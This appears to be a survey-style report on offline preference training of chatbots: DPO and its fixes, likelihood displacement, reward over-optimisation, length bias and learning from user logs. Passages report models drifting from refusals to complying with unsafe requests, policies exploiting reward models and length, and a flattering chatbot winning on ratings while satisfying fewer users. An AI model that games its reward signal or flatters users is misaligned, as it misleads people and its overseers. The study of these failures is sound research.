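The analysis suggests a cheap repair for DPO. Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which trains on the recorded pairs with the DPO loss and adds the missing KL penalty:

$$\min_\pi \; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]$$

At each step, the policy generates new responses, which the developer uses only to estimate the KL divergence, so they need no labels or reward model. In the three-response example, the high-C policy would produce C in most of its samples and receive a large penalty. Among all policies with a 10-to-1 ratio of A to B, the KL divergence is lowest when C has a probability of about 1.5%. Even a small penalty therefore determines C's probability, which the DPO loss leaves open.

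Song and colleagues first tested HyPO on summarizing Reddit posts, using two sizes of the Pythia model, with GPT-4 as the judge. They then tested it on general chat, using Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. MT-Bench tests two-turn conversations, and the AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for answer length.

| Test | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 1.4 billion parameters: win rate | 42.2% | 46.4% |
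| Summaries, 1.4 billion parameters: KL divergence | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Summaries, 2.8 billion parameters: win rate | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| Summaries, 2.8 billion parameters: KL divergence | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3 chat: AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3 chat: MT-Bench score | 7.75 | 8.09 |

The improvement in the larger summarisation model is fairly convincing, because the win rates varied by less than two points across three runs. In the smaller model they varied by about 2.5 points, so the 4-point gain is less certain. For chat, the starting model scored 26.0% on AlpacaEval and 8.10 on MT-Bench. DPO raised the AlpacaEval score but lowered the MT-Bench score, while HyPO raised the AlpacaEval score by more and left the MT-Bench score almost unchanged. The researchers trained only the last four layers of the chat model to save compute, so full training might give different results.

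HyPO still did worse than published results for PPO on the summarisation task. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that coverage may not explain the whole advantage of online RLHF, and suggest that a separate reward model may also generalise better. HyPO also gives up some of the efficiency that draws developers to offline training, because the policy has to generate text throughout the run. The penalty applies to every unfamiliar response, so HyPO would suppress C just as strongly if it were an excellent answer.

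### Chi-squared regularisation

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) accepts that DPO lacks protection against poor coverage but looks for a remedy that needs no new responses. It argues that the KL divergence is the wrong penalty because it grows only with the logarithm of the ratio $z = \pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the best KL-regularised policy can write a response up to about $e^{R/\beta}$ times as often as the reference model, or 22,000 times when $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

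The chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio itself. It also has a direct connection to coverage, which Huang and colleagues measure by an average ratio where the earlier definition used the largest one:

$$\mathcal{C}^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

This average ratio is the chi-squared divergence, apart from a constant shift and scale, so penalising the divergence penalises a policy for being poorly covered. In the three-response example, the average ratio is 1.6 for the low-C policy and 79 for the high-C policy. These differ by a factor of 48, while the policies' KL divergences differ by a factor of 10.

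Their algorithm, χPO, uses both penalties and requires a one-line change to DPO's code. Where DPO computes the implicit reward as $\beta \log z$, χPO uses $\beta(z + \log z)$, and it clips the difference between the two responses' rewards in each pair. With the new penalty, the best policy can write a response at most about $1 + R/\beta$ times as often as the reference model, up to a constant factor. With the same numbers as before, $1 + R/\beta$ is 11.

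Huang and colleagues prove that χPO needs only single-policy coverage. For any policy $\pi^\star$ chosen for comparison and a suitable $\beta$, the loss in average reward is at most a constant times:

$$V_{\max}\, e^{2R} \sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{C}^{\pi^\star} \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

The set $\Pi$ contains the policies the network can represent, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest difference in implicit reward that any of them assigns between two responses. The coverage constant applies only to the comparison policy. A developer would need about 48 times as many comparisons to match the high-C policy as to match the low-C policy.

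The one-line change is not enough by itself. If the file compares only A with B, the χPO loss still doesn't depend directly on C. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.107, 0.003 and 0.89 has the same χPO loss as the low-C policy. The protection comes from the limit $V_{\max}$, which applies to all responses, recorded or not. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the high-C policy implies under DPO that C is better than B by 0.84 points, which is believable. Under χPO it implies a difference of 9.7 points. A developer who knows that rewards differ by at most a point or two can reject such a policy, but only by checking responses outside the file. Huang and colleagues clip the rewards in the loss because removing such policies in advance may be difficult in practice, but the clipping acts only on recorded pairs.

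The theorem also needs a $\beta$ suited to the comparison policy's coverage. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find the best value from the data, and a value chosen without knowing the coverage gives a somewhat weaker guarantee. The factor $e^{2R}$ is about 22,000 when rewards span five points, so the bound is useful for comparing algorithms but not for deciding how many labels to buy.

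A more familiar fix adds a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss to keep the probability of the recorded responses high. In the three-response example, this favours the low-C policy. Huang and colleagues prove that the term doesn't provide single-policy guarantees in general. Earlier proofs relied on a convexity condition that language models don't satisfy. The term could still help in many real cases.

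### Coverage that improves during training

Pessimism and χPO make better use of a fixed dataset. Kim and colleagues ask how much a developer gains by replacing the dataset as the model learns. They study on-policy DPO, a form of iterative DPO in which the current policy generates every pair of responses in each new batch.

Suppose the reference model gives a good kind of answer once in 1,000 responses. The first 10,000 pairs contain it about 20 times, which may be enough for training to raise its frequency to one in 20. The next 10,000 pairs, sampled from the updated model, contain it about 1,000 times, so the second round has far better evidence about it. A fixed file of 20,000 pairs from the reference model would contain it only about 40 times.

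Kim and colleagues prove a lower bound for every method that learns only from responses by the initial policy, including DPO and any pessimistic alternative. To bring the policy's parameters within a distance $\epsilon$ of the ideal ones in the worst case, such a method needs a number of comparisons proportional to at least $C/\epsilon^2$. For on-policy DPO, they prove that the following total is enough, leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors:

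$$\max\left(\frac{R^2}{\epsilon^2}, \; C \ln\frac{R}{\epsilon}\right)$$

In this result, $R$ limits how far the ideal parameters can be from the reference model's, and $C$ is a feature-based measure of coverage. Both methods need about $C$ comparisons to get started, since neither can learn from a good answer that the model never writes. After that, poor coverage increases the number of comparisons the offline learner needs for every further gain in accuracy, but it slows the on-policy learner only in the early rounds.

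In their introduction, Kim and colleagues simplify the on-policy total to $C \ln(1/\epsilon)$. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ that is $2.3C$, compared with $100C$ offline. The full formula gives a smaller difference. With $R$ at 10 and $C$ at 10,000, the offline requirement is 1,000,000 and the on-policy one is 46,000, about 22 times smaller. With $C$ at 500, the requirements would be 50,000 and 10,000. The gap narrows because the term $R^2/\epsilon^2$ doesn't depend on coverage, so fresh data help most when the initial data are poor.

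Under an additional assumption about how quickly coverage worsens with distance from the ideal policy, Kim and colleagues also show that large batches of labels are most valuable at the start, when good answers are rare, and at the end, when the policy must be precise.

Their bounds assume that the policy is a simple function of fixed features, that some setting of its parameters gives the ideal policy, and that the ideal policy's responses vary in every feature. A real network's features change as it trains. The bounds also require new labels that reflect the true preferences in every round. If a frozen reward model supplies the labels, the policy converges to that model's preferences, including its mistakes. In the result of Song and colleagues, by contrast, RLHF gains from fresh responses even though its labels are fixed.

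Kim and colleagues also propose a hybrid sampler that removes the dependence on $C$. It draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution that the developer computes before training. The fixed half uses G-optimal design, a method from experimental design, to choose prompts and responses so that no combination of features is poorly measured. Two rounds are then enough, with batch sizes proportional to $dR^2/\epsilon^2$ for $d$ features.

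The fixed half shows that offline data can be very informative if someone designs them for the purpose. Designing them for a chatbot is harder, because the method has to solve an optimisation problem over all possible responses to every prompt. With 4,096 features and the values above, the formula also gives about 41 million comparisons before constants. Zhu and colleagues suggest a simpler version, asking raters about the pairs whose feature differences the existing data measure least well. A developer could apply that to a pool of candidate responses before paying for labels.

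### Where chatbots depart from the theorems

The results for DPO, χPO and on-policy DPO assume that the reference model generated the first set of responses, which is often not the case. For example, the preference pairs for Olmo 3's reasoning version came from two Qwen models. Kim and colleagues note that $C$ must then describe the coverage of whichever model generated the data. This can make coverage better or worse. A stronger model may often produce good answers that the reference model almost never produces, but its data may contain few of the mistakes that the policy makes during training.

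All these guarantees also require each response to have a single underlying score. If preferences can be circular, the best policy is instead one that no rival beats on average. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee finding such a policy with only single-policy coverage. They do prove a guarantee for an iterative version of χPO, in which the policy competes against itself, but the data must cover more than one policy.

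The negative result for DPO describes the worst policy that fits the data, and training may not find that policy. Suppose the model in the three-response example stored a separate adjustable number for each response, and training started from the reference model. Each DPO step would raise the number for A, lower the number for B by the same amount, and leave C's unchanged. By the time A was 10 times as likely as B, the probabilities would be about 0.904, 0.090 and 0.006, close to the low-C policy. Song and colleagues say their theory does not cover which policy training finds. A real network has no separate number for each response, so a step that changes A and B also changes C, in a direction that depends on which features C shares with them.

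## What goes wrong as the model moves away from its data?

At the start of a DPO run, the policy is a copy of the reference model. If that model also generated the recorded pairs, they are a fair sample of the policy's responses at that point. Each update changes the policy, but the pairs stay the same. Later in the run, the policy may generate responses unlike any that raters compared, while the loss still depends on responses the policy now rarely generates.

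### Shifts in responses, prompts and sources

This growing difference between the policy's responses and the recorded ones is a distribution shift, a mismatch between the data a model learned from and what it later receives or produces. Two other shifts can exist before training starts. Users may ask for things that the recorded prompts don't cover, and other models may have written the recorded responses.

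Open preference datasets contain relatively few prompts for some common uses of chatbots. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the prompts in several widely used datasets. About half the prompts in two of them, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, were requests for information. Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each made up 2–6% of the prompts in the four general datasets. By comparison, brainstorming made up 11.2% of the customer requests in OpenAI's InstructGPT study, although the two projects sorted prompts differently.

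Training can also damage skills that the prompts leave out. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on 549 preference pairs about company filings. In about 70% of them, the chosen response was a long analytical answer and the rejected one was a shorter, vaguer version. The rest covered tool calls. Yuan then tested the model on a task absent from the pairs, sorting requests into five categories, which needs a one-label answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 30 points across eight runs.

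The pairs also left out extracting details from filings, but accuracy on that task fell by only 0.55 points, so a gap in the prompts doesn't by itself predict damage. The sorting task's short labels were the furthest from the long answers that training favoured, and the extraction task shared companies and filing sections with the pairs. Three tasks are too few to show which difference mattered. Strict scoring can also easily exaggerate the damage. Partway through Yuan's training, extraction accuracy was 62% under strict matching but 99% when the scorer accepted "Item 1" in place of "1".

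Preference pairs written by other models, like those used to train Olmo 3, may contain few of the mistakes that the model in training makes. A developer can avoid this mismatch by sampling the pairs from that model, but training can still go wrong.

### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The DPO loss can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses both start with a log-probability of −100, and training lowers them to −110 and −130. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss on the pair falls from 0.69 to 0.13, yet the model is about 22,000 times less likely to write the chosen response. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement and define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss decreases.

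The lost probability has to go to other responses. To see which ones gain, Razin and colleagues studied one-word responses. They took prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, fine-tuned three models to give the chosen word, and then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen word's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen word | Words that gained |
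|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another spelling of No, but also Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of No, but also Yes and Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of Sure, but also Maybe, No and Never |

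The model treats each spelling of a word as a separate token, even when two spellings differ only by a capital letter or a leading space. When the two words had opposite meanings, the lost probability went mainly to harmless variants, but when they had similar meanings, some of it went to words that meant the opposite of the chosen one. IPO, the squared-loss alternative to DPO, gave similar results.

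The cause is how a language model scores words. The model computes an internal state from the text so far, and each word's score is the inner product of that state with the word's own vector. DPO moves the state in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's vector, so any feature the two words share cancels out.

Suppose each vector has two entries, one for negative meaning and one for emphasis. No is (1, 0), Never is (1, 1) and Yes is (−1, −0.5). The difference between No and Never is (0, −1), whose entry for negative meaning is zero. Moving the state 8 units in that direction leaves No's score unchanged, lowers Never's by 8 and raises Yes's by 4. If the model started at 85% No, 10% Never and 5% Yes, it ends at 24% No and 76% Yes. The DPO loss still falls, from 0.69 to 0.37 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

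For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score that a developer can compute before training:

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

Here $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. The researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell, though in the groups with low scores it rose.

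An earlier paper, *Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024), had linked displacement to pairs of responses that differ by only a few edits. When Razin and colleagues ranked the same data by edit distance, the ranking didn't predict displacement. A model can represent two refusals almost identically even when they share few words, and changing one digit can make a right answer wrong.

### Harmless and harmful displacement

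Some decline is normal. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first. If that works well, the chosen responses resemble the reference model's own samples, and their average log-ratio is approximately:

$$-\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big]$$

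This average can't be positive, so any movement of the policy lowers it. In their experiments, win rates at first rose as the chosen responses became less likely (displacement), and fell only after the likelihood had dropped further. This explains why displacement and improvement often occur together, but it isn't the only cause of displacement, because Razin and colleagues also found it in models that had skipped the fine-tuning stage.

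Displacement can also concentrate probability on whatever the model already favours. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) calls this the squeezing effect. After two responses diverge, training pushes down each later token of the rejected response without pushing up a specific alternative in the same position. Suppose the next token is A with a probability of 60%, B with 30%, C with 9% and the rejected token with 1%. Pushing down the rejected token raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so A gains most. A step of size 5 takes A to 89%, B to 10% and C to 1%. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports this pattern in Pythia-410M, a very small model, where high-confidence outputs gained probability while both recorded responses lost it.

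Maths seems especially vulnerable to this, because few responses to a problem are correct and displaced probability could easily go to a wrong one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four papers from 2024 and 2025 that found DPO tended to harm performance in maths and reasoning. But Djuhera and colleagues ran DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with five datasets, and each dataset raised both models' scores on two maths benchmarks.

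Displacement did clear harm when Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to each unsafe prompt. A judge model identified the refusals, which counted as better than answers that complied. If both responses refused or both complied, a reward model picked the better one. Training on these pairs with DPO cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma, and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on prompts held out from training.

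In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so most of the training taught the models to prefer one refusal to another. As with No and Never, what the responses had in common cancelled out, and probability moved from refusals to answers that complied. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of harmful answers, also lowered the refusal rate. The models had written all these responses themselves, so the damage didn't come from training on another model's responses. DPO on human-labeled responses from a varied group of other models caused neither displacement nor a drop in refusals.

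This training run was unusually narrow because it used only unsafe prompts. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless in that setting. Displacement is most dangerous when a developer samples pairs of responses from a model that already behaves fairly well, because the two responses will often be nearly the same.

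### Keeping the chosen response likely

A simple repair is to add the supervised fine-tuning term mentioned earlier, which rewards the policy for keeping the chosen response likely:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the added term. *Smaug* was one of several 2024 papers to propose a similar term. In the refusal experiment, adding the term prevented the drop in refusals.

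But the term directly protects only the recorded chosen responses. Yuan's training included it, with the log-probability averaged over tokens and $\lambda$ at 0.5. The chosen responses stayed about as likely as before, and more than 96% of the growing gap came from making the rejected ones less likely. The score on the sorting task still fell by 30 points. Yuan ran no comparison without the term, so the experiment shows that serious damage can remain with it, but not how much damage it prevented.

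In the refusal experiment, training on more distinct pairs raised the refusal rate by more than the added term did. Razin and colleagues ran DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, after adjusting for length. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. Discarding at least 85% of the data is costly if people labelled it, though a developer could score candidate pairs first and pay for labels only on the distinct ones.

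Results from Olmo 3 also favour pairs whose two responses differ clearly. When Ettinger and colleagues updated their AI-judged data with responses from stronger models, their development model averaged 55.4 on nine benchmarks, no better than the 55.5 it reached with the older Olmo 2 data. They suspect that the new responses were all so good that they differed too little. Making sure that weaker models always contributed a response raised the average to 56.3, and using the worst response as the rejected one raised it to 57.4. They didn't report whether displacement had changed, so the gain may simply have come from clearer differences in quality.

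### A penalty on two responses

DPO comes from an objective with a KL penalty, yet the penalty does little to hold the policy in place. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that the same loss also follows from a much weaker objective, whose penalty covers only the recorded responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \sum_{y \in S_x} \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

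The set $S_x$ contains the recorded responses to prompt $x$, usually two. When the sum covers every possible response, it is the KL divergence, which is never negative. A sum over only two responses can be negative, which turns the penalty into a bonus. For example, the reference model might give a recorded response a probability of 0.2. That response adds nothing to the sum if the policy also gives it 0.2, but adds −0.074 if the policy lowers its probability to 0.074. The policy can move the lost probability to an unrecorded response without adding to the penalty, because the sum leaves that response out.

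Each term is lowest when the policy gives the recorded response $1/e$, or 37%, of its original probability. Pipano and colleagues prove that the best policy for the weaker objective reduces the probability of every recorded response to 37% of its original value or less, provided that some unrecorded response has at least as high a reward. Such a response almost always exists when only two are recorded. DPO training doesn't have to end at such a policy, because the full objective leads to the same loss. But nothing in the loss favours the full penalty over the partial one, which is also why it doesn't distinguish between the policies in the earlier three-response example.

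Their proposed loss, SquaredPO, uses a penalty that is lowest when a recorded response keeps its original probability. DPO computes the implicit reward as $\beta \log z$, where $z$ is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, while SquaredPO uses $\beta (\log z)/z$. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the chosen response's probability doesn't change, DPO must make the rejected response about 22,000 times less likely to create a reward gap of 1, but SquaredPO only has to cut that response's probability to about 17% of its original value. Pipano and colleagues tested the loss on Llama-3-8B-Instruct over four passes through a summarisation dataset. They report less displacement and more resistance to overtraining than with DPO, and competitive scores on standard benchmarks.

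### Over-optimisation against a frozen reward model

Over-optimisation occurs when the training signal keeps improving while true quality falls. Researchers first studied it in detail in RLHF with a frozen reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed more human judgements than they could afford, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then trained a policy against a small reward model and checked the results with the gold model.

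As training went on, the gold score rose and then fell, closely following the formula $R(d) = d(a - b \log d)$. Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model and its data. If the formula holds throughout, the gold score returns to its starting level when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

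Simple random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose its scores are the sum of true quality and equally variable noise, both normally distributed. A response that scores 4 points above average then has an expected true quality 2 points above average. Training for higher scores would raise true quality by half as much as the scores, but would never lower it. The reward model's errors must therefore be less regular than this. For example, it may give high scores to poor responses unlike any in its training data.

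Training the reward model on more comparisons reduced the problem. In one test, four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times instead of once left it unchanged. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. It kept the policy from moving as far but didn't raise the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL penalty result may depend on their training settings.

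### The same rise and fall without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model, but quality follows a similar curve. In a 2024 study, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$ each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three losses, the win rate rose with the KL divergence up to a point and then fell.

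With the looser values of $\beta$, the 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. Win rates then declined as the KL divergence kept growing. Repeated exposure to the same pairs can't have caused the decline, because it began before most of the pairs had been used.

Model size and the choice of loss both affected over-optimisation. The smallest model moved furthest from its reference and showed signs of over-optimisation almost at once, while the largest showed little or none with IPO. The formula from Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted them about equally well, so the good fit is only weak evidence that the causes are the same.

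In RLHF, training can push the policy toward new responses that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. In DPO, the policy defines its own implicit reward, so an error about an unseen response directly changes how often the policy writes it. Rafailov and colleagues showed this in a toy problem with three choices at each step and a single recorded preference between two sequences. They fine-tuned a small network on the preferred sequence, then trained it with each of the three losses. Under every loss, the network gave substantial probability to sequences outside the data, while both recorded sequences became less likely.

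The usual training measurements, the loss and the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly, did not predict the win rate among models of the same size. So a developer who wants to stop training at the right time has to generate new responses and judge them, even if the training doesn't require any.

### Stopping early and removing bad pairs

Ettinger and colleagues chose the stopping point for Olmo 3 by experiment. Each run made one pass through its data, so a smaller dataset also meant a shorter run. Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles, stopped improving or fell after about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on the maths competition AIME 2024 were still rising at that point. No single stopping point suited every skill, so the team used benchmarks and informal testing to choose among its runs.

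Wrong labels are another reason to stop early, because DPO's weighting gives them more influence as the policy learns the true ranking. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong and the policy has learned the true ranking with a reward gap of 2 on every pair. Each wrongly labelled pair then has a weight of 0.88, and each correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.12. The wrong labels supply about 65% of the total weight, so further training mostly teaches the policy to copy the labelling errors.

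Djuhera and colleagues looked for such pairs by scoring both responses with an independent reward model. In four of the five datasets they examined, the recorded choice scored higher in only 70–80% of cases. The remaining cases are not all labelling errors, since the reward model also makes mistakes.

They then filtered and combined all five datasets into a mixture called UltraMix. Keeping only pairs with good prompts and consistent rewards improved the average score slightly but lowered scores on programming and instruction following, because the filter had removed too many useful examples. After they restored some of these, UltraMix had 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than the best single dataset. All eight models they tested had a higher average across 14 benchmarks when trained on UltraMix than on that dataset. For the main Llama model, the average rose from 54.0 to 56.0. The researchers revised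 the mixture after seeing results on the same benchmarks, so the gain on new tasks may be smaller.

### Longer answers

Length is a common side feature that the policy learns along with quality. Human and AI judges often prefer the more detailed answer, so chosen responses tend to be longer. In a fifth of Olmo 3's unfiltered pairs, the chosen response was over 530 tokens longer than the rejected one. A policy can lower its loss on such data by favouring length, whatever the extra words contain. Its responses can then become longer than any in the dataset, which has no comparisons at those lengths to correct the habit.

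Weaker models rely on length more. Rafailov and colleagues found that the length of a new response predicted its implicit reward much more strongly in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, and more strongly when a tight KL budget kept the policy near its reference. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to move away from its reference, learns the simplest feature that separates the pairs. Correcting for length in the loss didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so the policies were probably exploiting other features as well.

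For the chat version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues corrected the data instead. In ordinary chat and multi-turn conversations, they kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. The resulting model wrote much shorter answers and scored lower on maths tests, where writing out more steps helps, but it almost always did better in the team's informal tests. During reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter version also improved more steadily and finished with better results than one trained without length control, possibly because shorter answers made better use of the 8,000-token limit on each response.

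## What can logs of user conversations teach, and what do they hide?

Most of the preference data described so far comes from deliberate comparisons of two responses. In ordinary use, a deployed chatbot also produces a record of what people asked, what it answered and how they reacted. Companies collect far more of this logged feedback than they could buy from labellers, and it comes from customers making real requests. But users can react only to the responses the chatbot gave, and most don't rate them.

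### One answer and a few ratings

A rater who labels a preference pair reads two responses to the same prompt, but a chatbot user normally sees one. If she clicks thumbs-up, the developer learns that she liked the answer, but not whether she would have liked another one more. KTO can train a model on single ratings like this, but it can't supply reactions to responses that users never saw. If a chatbot has always answered tax questions with a long list, even a million logged conversations contain no reaction to a two-sentence answer.

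Some logs do contain comparisons. A user who presses a "regenerate" button sees a second response to the same prompt, and a support worker who corrects a suggestion provides a better one. These comparisons come mostly from cases where the first answer disappointed someone. T-Tech's corrections had this bias, which is probably one reason DPO made its customer-support model worse.

People who leave ratings also differ from those who don't. Suppose a chatbot satisfies 90% of its users, and 1% of the satisfied users and 5% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating. Thumbs-up then make up 64% of the ratings. A more flattering version satisfies only 85% of users, but the flattery leads 3% of the satisfied ones to leave a rating, while the rate among dissatisfied users stays at 5%. Thumbs-up now make up 77% of the ratings, so a developer who compared the two shares would release the version that satisfies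 fewer users.

Even an honest rating measures approval, and people may approve of an answer because it agrees with them. Someone who asks whether to quit her job for a doubtful business idea may give encouragement a better rating than a fair warning. She may not find out for a year which answer was better, and by then nobody will connect the outcome to the rating.

Privacy and consent further limit which conversations can be used. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta screened conversations for identifying details before using them for annotation or training. People who ask about their health or debts probably mention such details more often, so the remaining conversations may underrepresent those subjects. If a service asks for consent to train on conversations, it also loses the conversations of everyone who declines.

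### Conversations shaped by the old model

In a long conversation, the old model's answers influence the user's later prompts. Suppose it responds to a vague request by guessing, and users often reply, "No, I meant the other file." A new model that asks which file they mean will rarely get that reply. It will instead have to handle answers to its question, which the log doesn't contain.

Nie and colleagues measured a related effect in the chatbots they built for Meta, which play characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained two copies of one model with reinforcement learning. One copy continued users' conversations with the latest model, and the other continued conversations with earlier versions. Both wrote new final responses during training, so their training differed in the prompts and conversation histories.

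The researchers then compared the copies in an A/B test, randomly assigning users to one or the other. They measured engagement breadth, which reflects how regularly people use the chatbot, and engagement depth, which reflects how much active users do with it. The copy trained on recent conversations scored 1.6% higher on breadth and 10.6% higher on depth. Users' interests may also have changed between the two sets of conversations, so the old model's influence may not explain the whole gap.

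A model can also pick up habits from old conversations. In another test, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so the model could not be rewarded directly for using them. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the policy imitating the style of earlier turns. They now clean the conversation histories and also check the reward model.

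### Why reweighting the log fails for text

Statisticians have a standard way to estimate how a new policy would perform from an old policy's log. Importance sampling gives extra weight to the recorded responses that the new policy would write more often:

$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(y_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the old policy, $\pi$ is the new one, and $r_i$ is the user's reaction to the logged response $y_i$. Suppose a chatbot gives short answers 20% of the time and long ones 80% of the time, and users approve of 70% of the short answers and 50% of the long ones. Its overall approval rate is 54%. To estimate the rate for a version that gives short answers 60% of the time, the developer weights each reaction to a short answer by 3 and each reaction to a long one by 0.5, which gives 62%.

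This estimate is correct on average if the old policy had some chance of giving each answer the new one might give, and if the log contains a reaction to each response. It is also fairly precise when there are only two kinds of answer. But the weight of a written response is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the new model makes each token 2% more likely than the old one did, a 200-token response has a weight of $1.02^{200}$, or about 52. If it makes each token 2% less likely, the weight is about 0.018.

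Over a large log, the weights average 1, so if every response had one of these two weights, about 19 in 1,000 would have the larger one. Those 19 would account for 98% of the total weight, and the developer's estimate would depend almost entirely on the reactions to them.

Real changes are less uniform, and increases on some tokens offset decreases on others. As a rough model, suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of $s$. For responses of $T$ tokens, a log of $n$ reactions is about as informative as $n e^{-Ts^2}$ equally weighted ones. The table applies this formula to 100,000 logged responses of 200 tokens each.

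| Typical change per token ($s$) | Equivalent number of equally weighted responses |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 92,000 |
| 0.1 | 13,500 |
| 0.2 | 34 |

So the method can work for a very small update, but preference training often moves the policy much further. In the same rough model, the useful fraction of the log is $e^{-2K}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence between the two policies for a whole response. The summarisation models that Song and colleagues trained ended with a KL divergence of at least 27 from their reference models. At $K = 27$, the fraction is about $10^{-24}$, and no company has a log large enough to compensate.

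Whole conversations make the problem worse. Ten answers of 200 tokens contain 2,000 choices, and a 2% increase in the probability of each chosen token gives a weight of about $10^{17}$.

A developer can cap the large weights, but this changes the estimate. In the example with two weights, a cap of 10 would reduce the average weight to 0.2, so if every user had approved, the estimated approval rate would be 20% instead of 100%. Dividing by the total weight corrects that error, but the same 19 responses in 1,000 would still account for more than 90% of the estimate.

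The other common approach is to train a model to predict users' reactions and apply it to the new policy's responses. This avoids the extreme weights, but the model must extrapolate wherever the new responses differ from the logged ones.

### Learning from recorded chats in 2019

Researchers tried to train chatbots from such logs well before ChatGPT. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, put more than 40 small dialogue models on a website and recorded 14,232 exchanges with users. People used the site's voting buttons too rarely to provide a good training signal, so the researchers calculated rewards from what users wrote. They rewarded responses that led to a positive mood, a longer conversation, more words from the user or laughter, which they measured by counting each "ha". They also rewarded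 the chatbot for asking questions and for staying close in meaning to the user's message.

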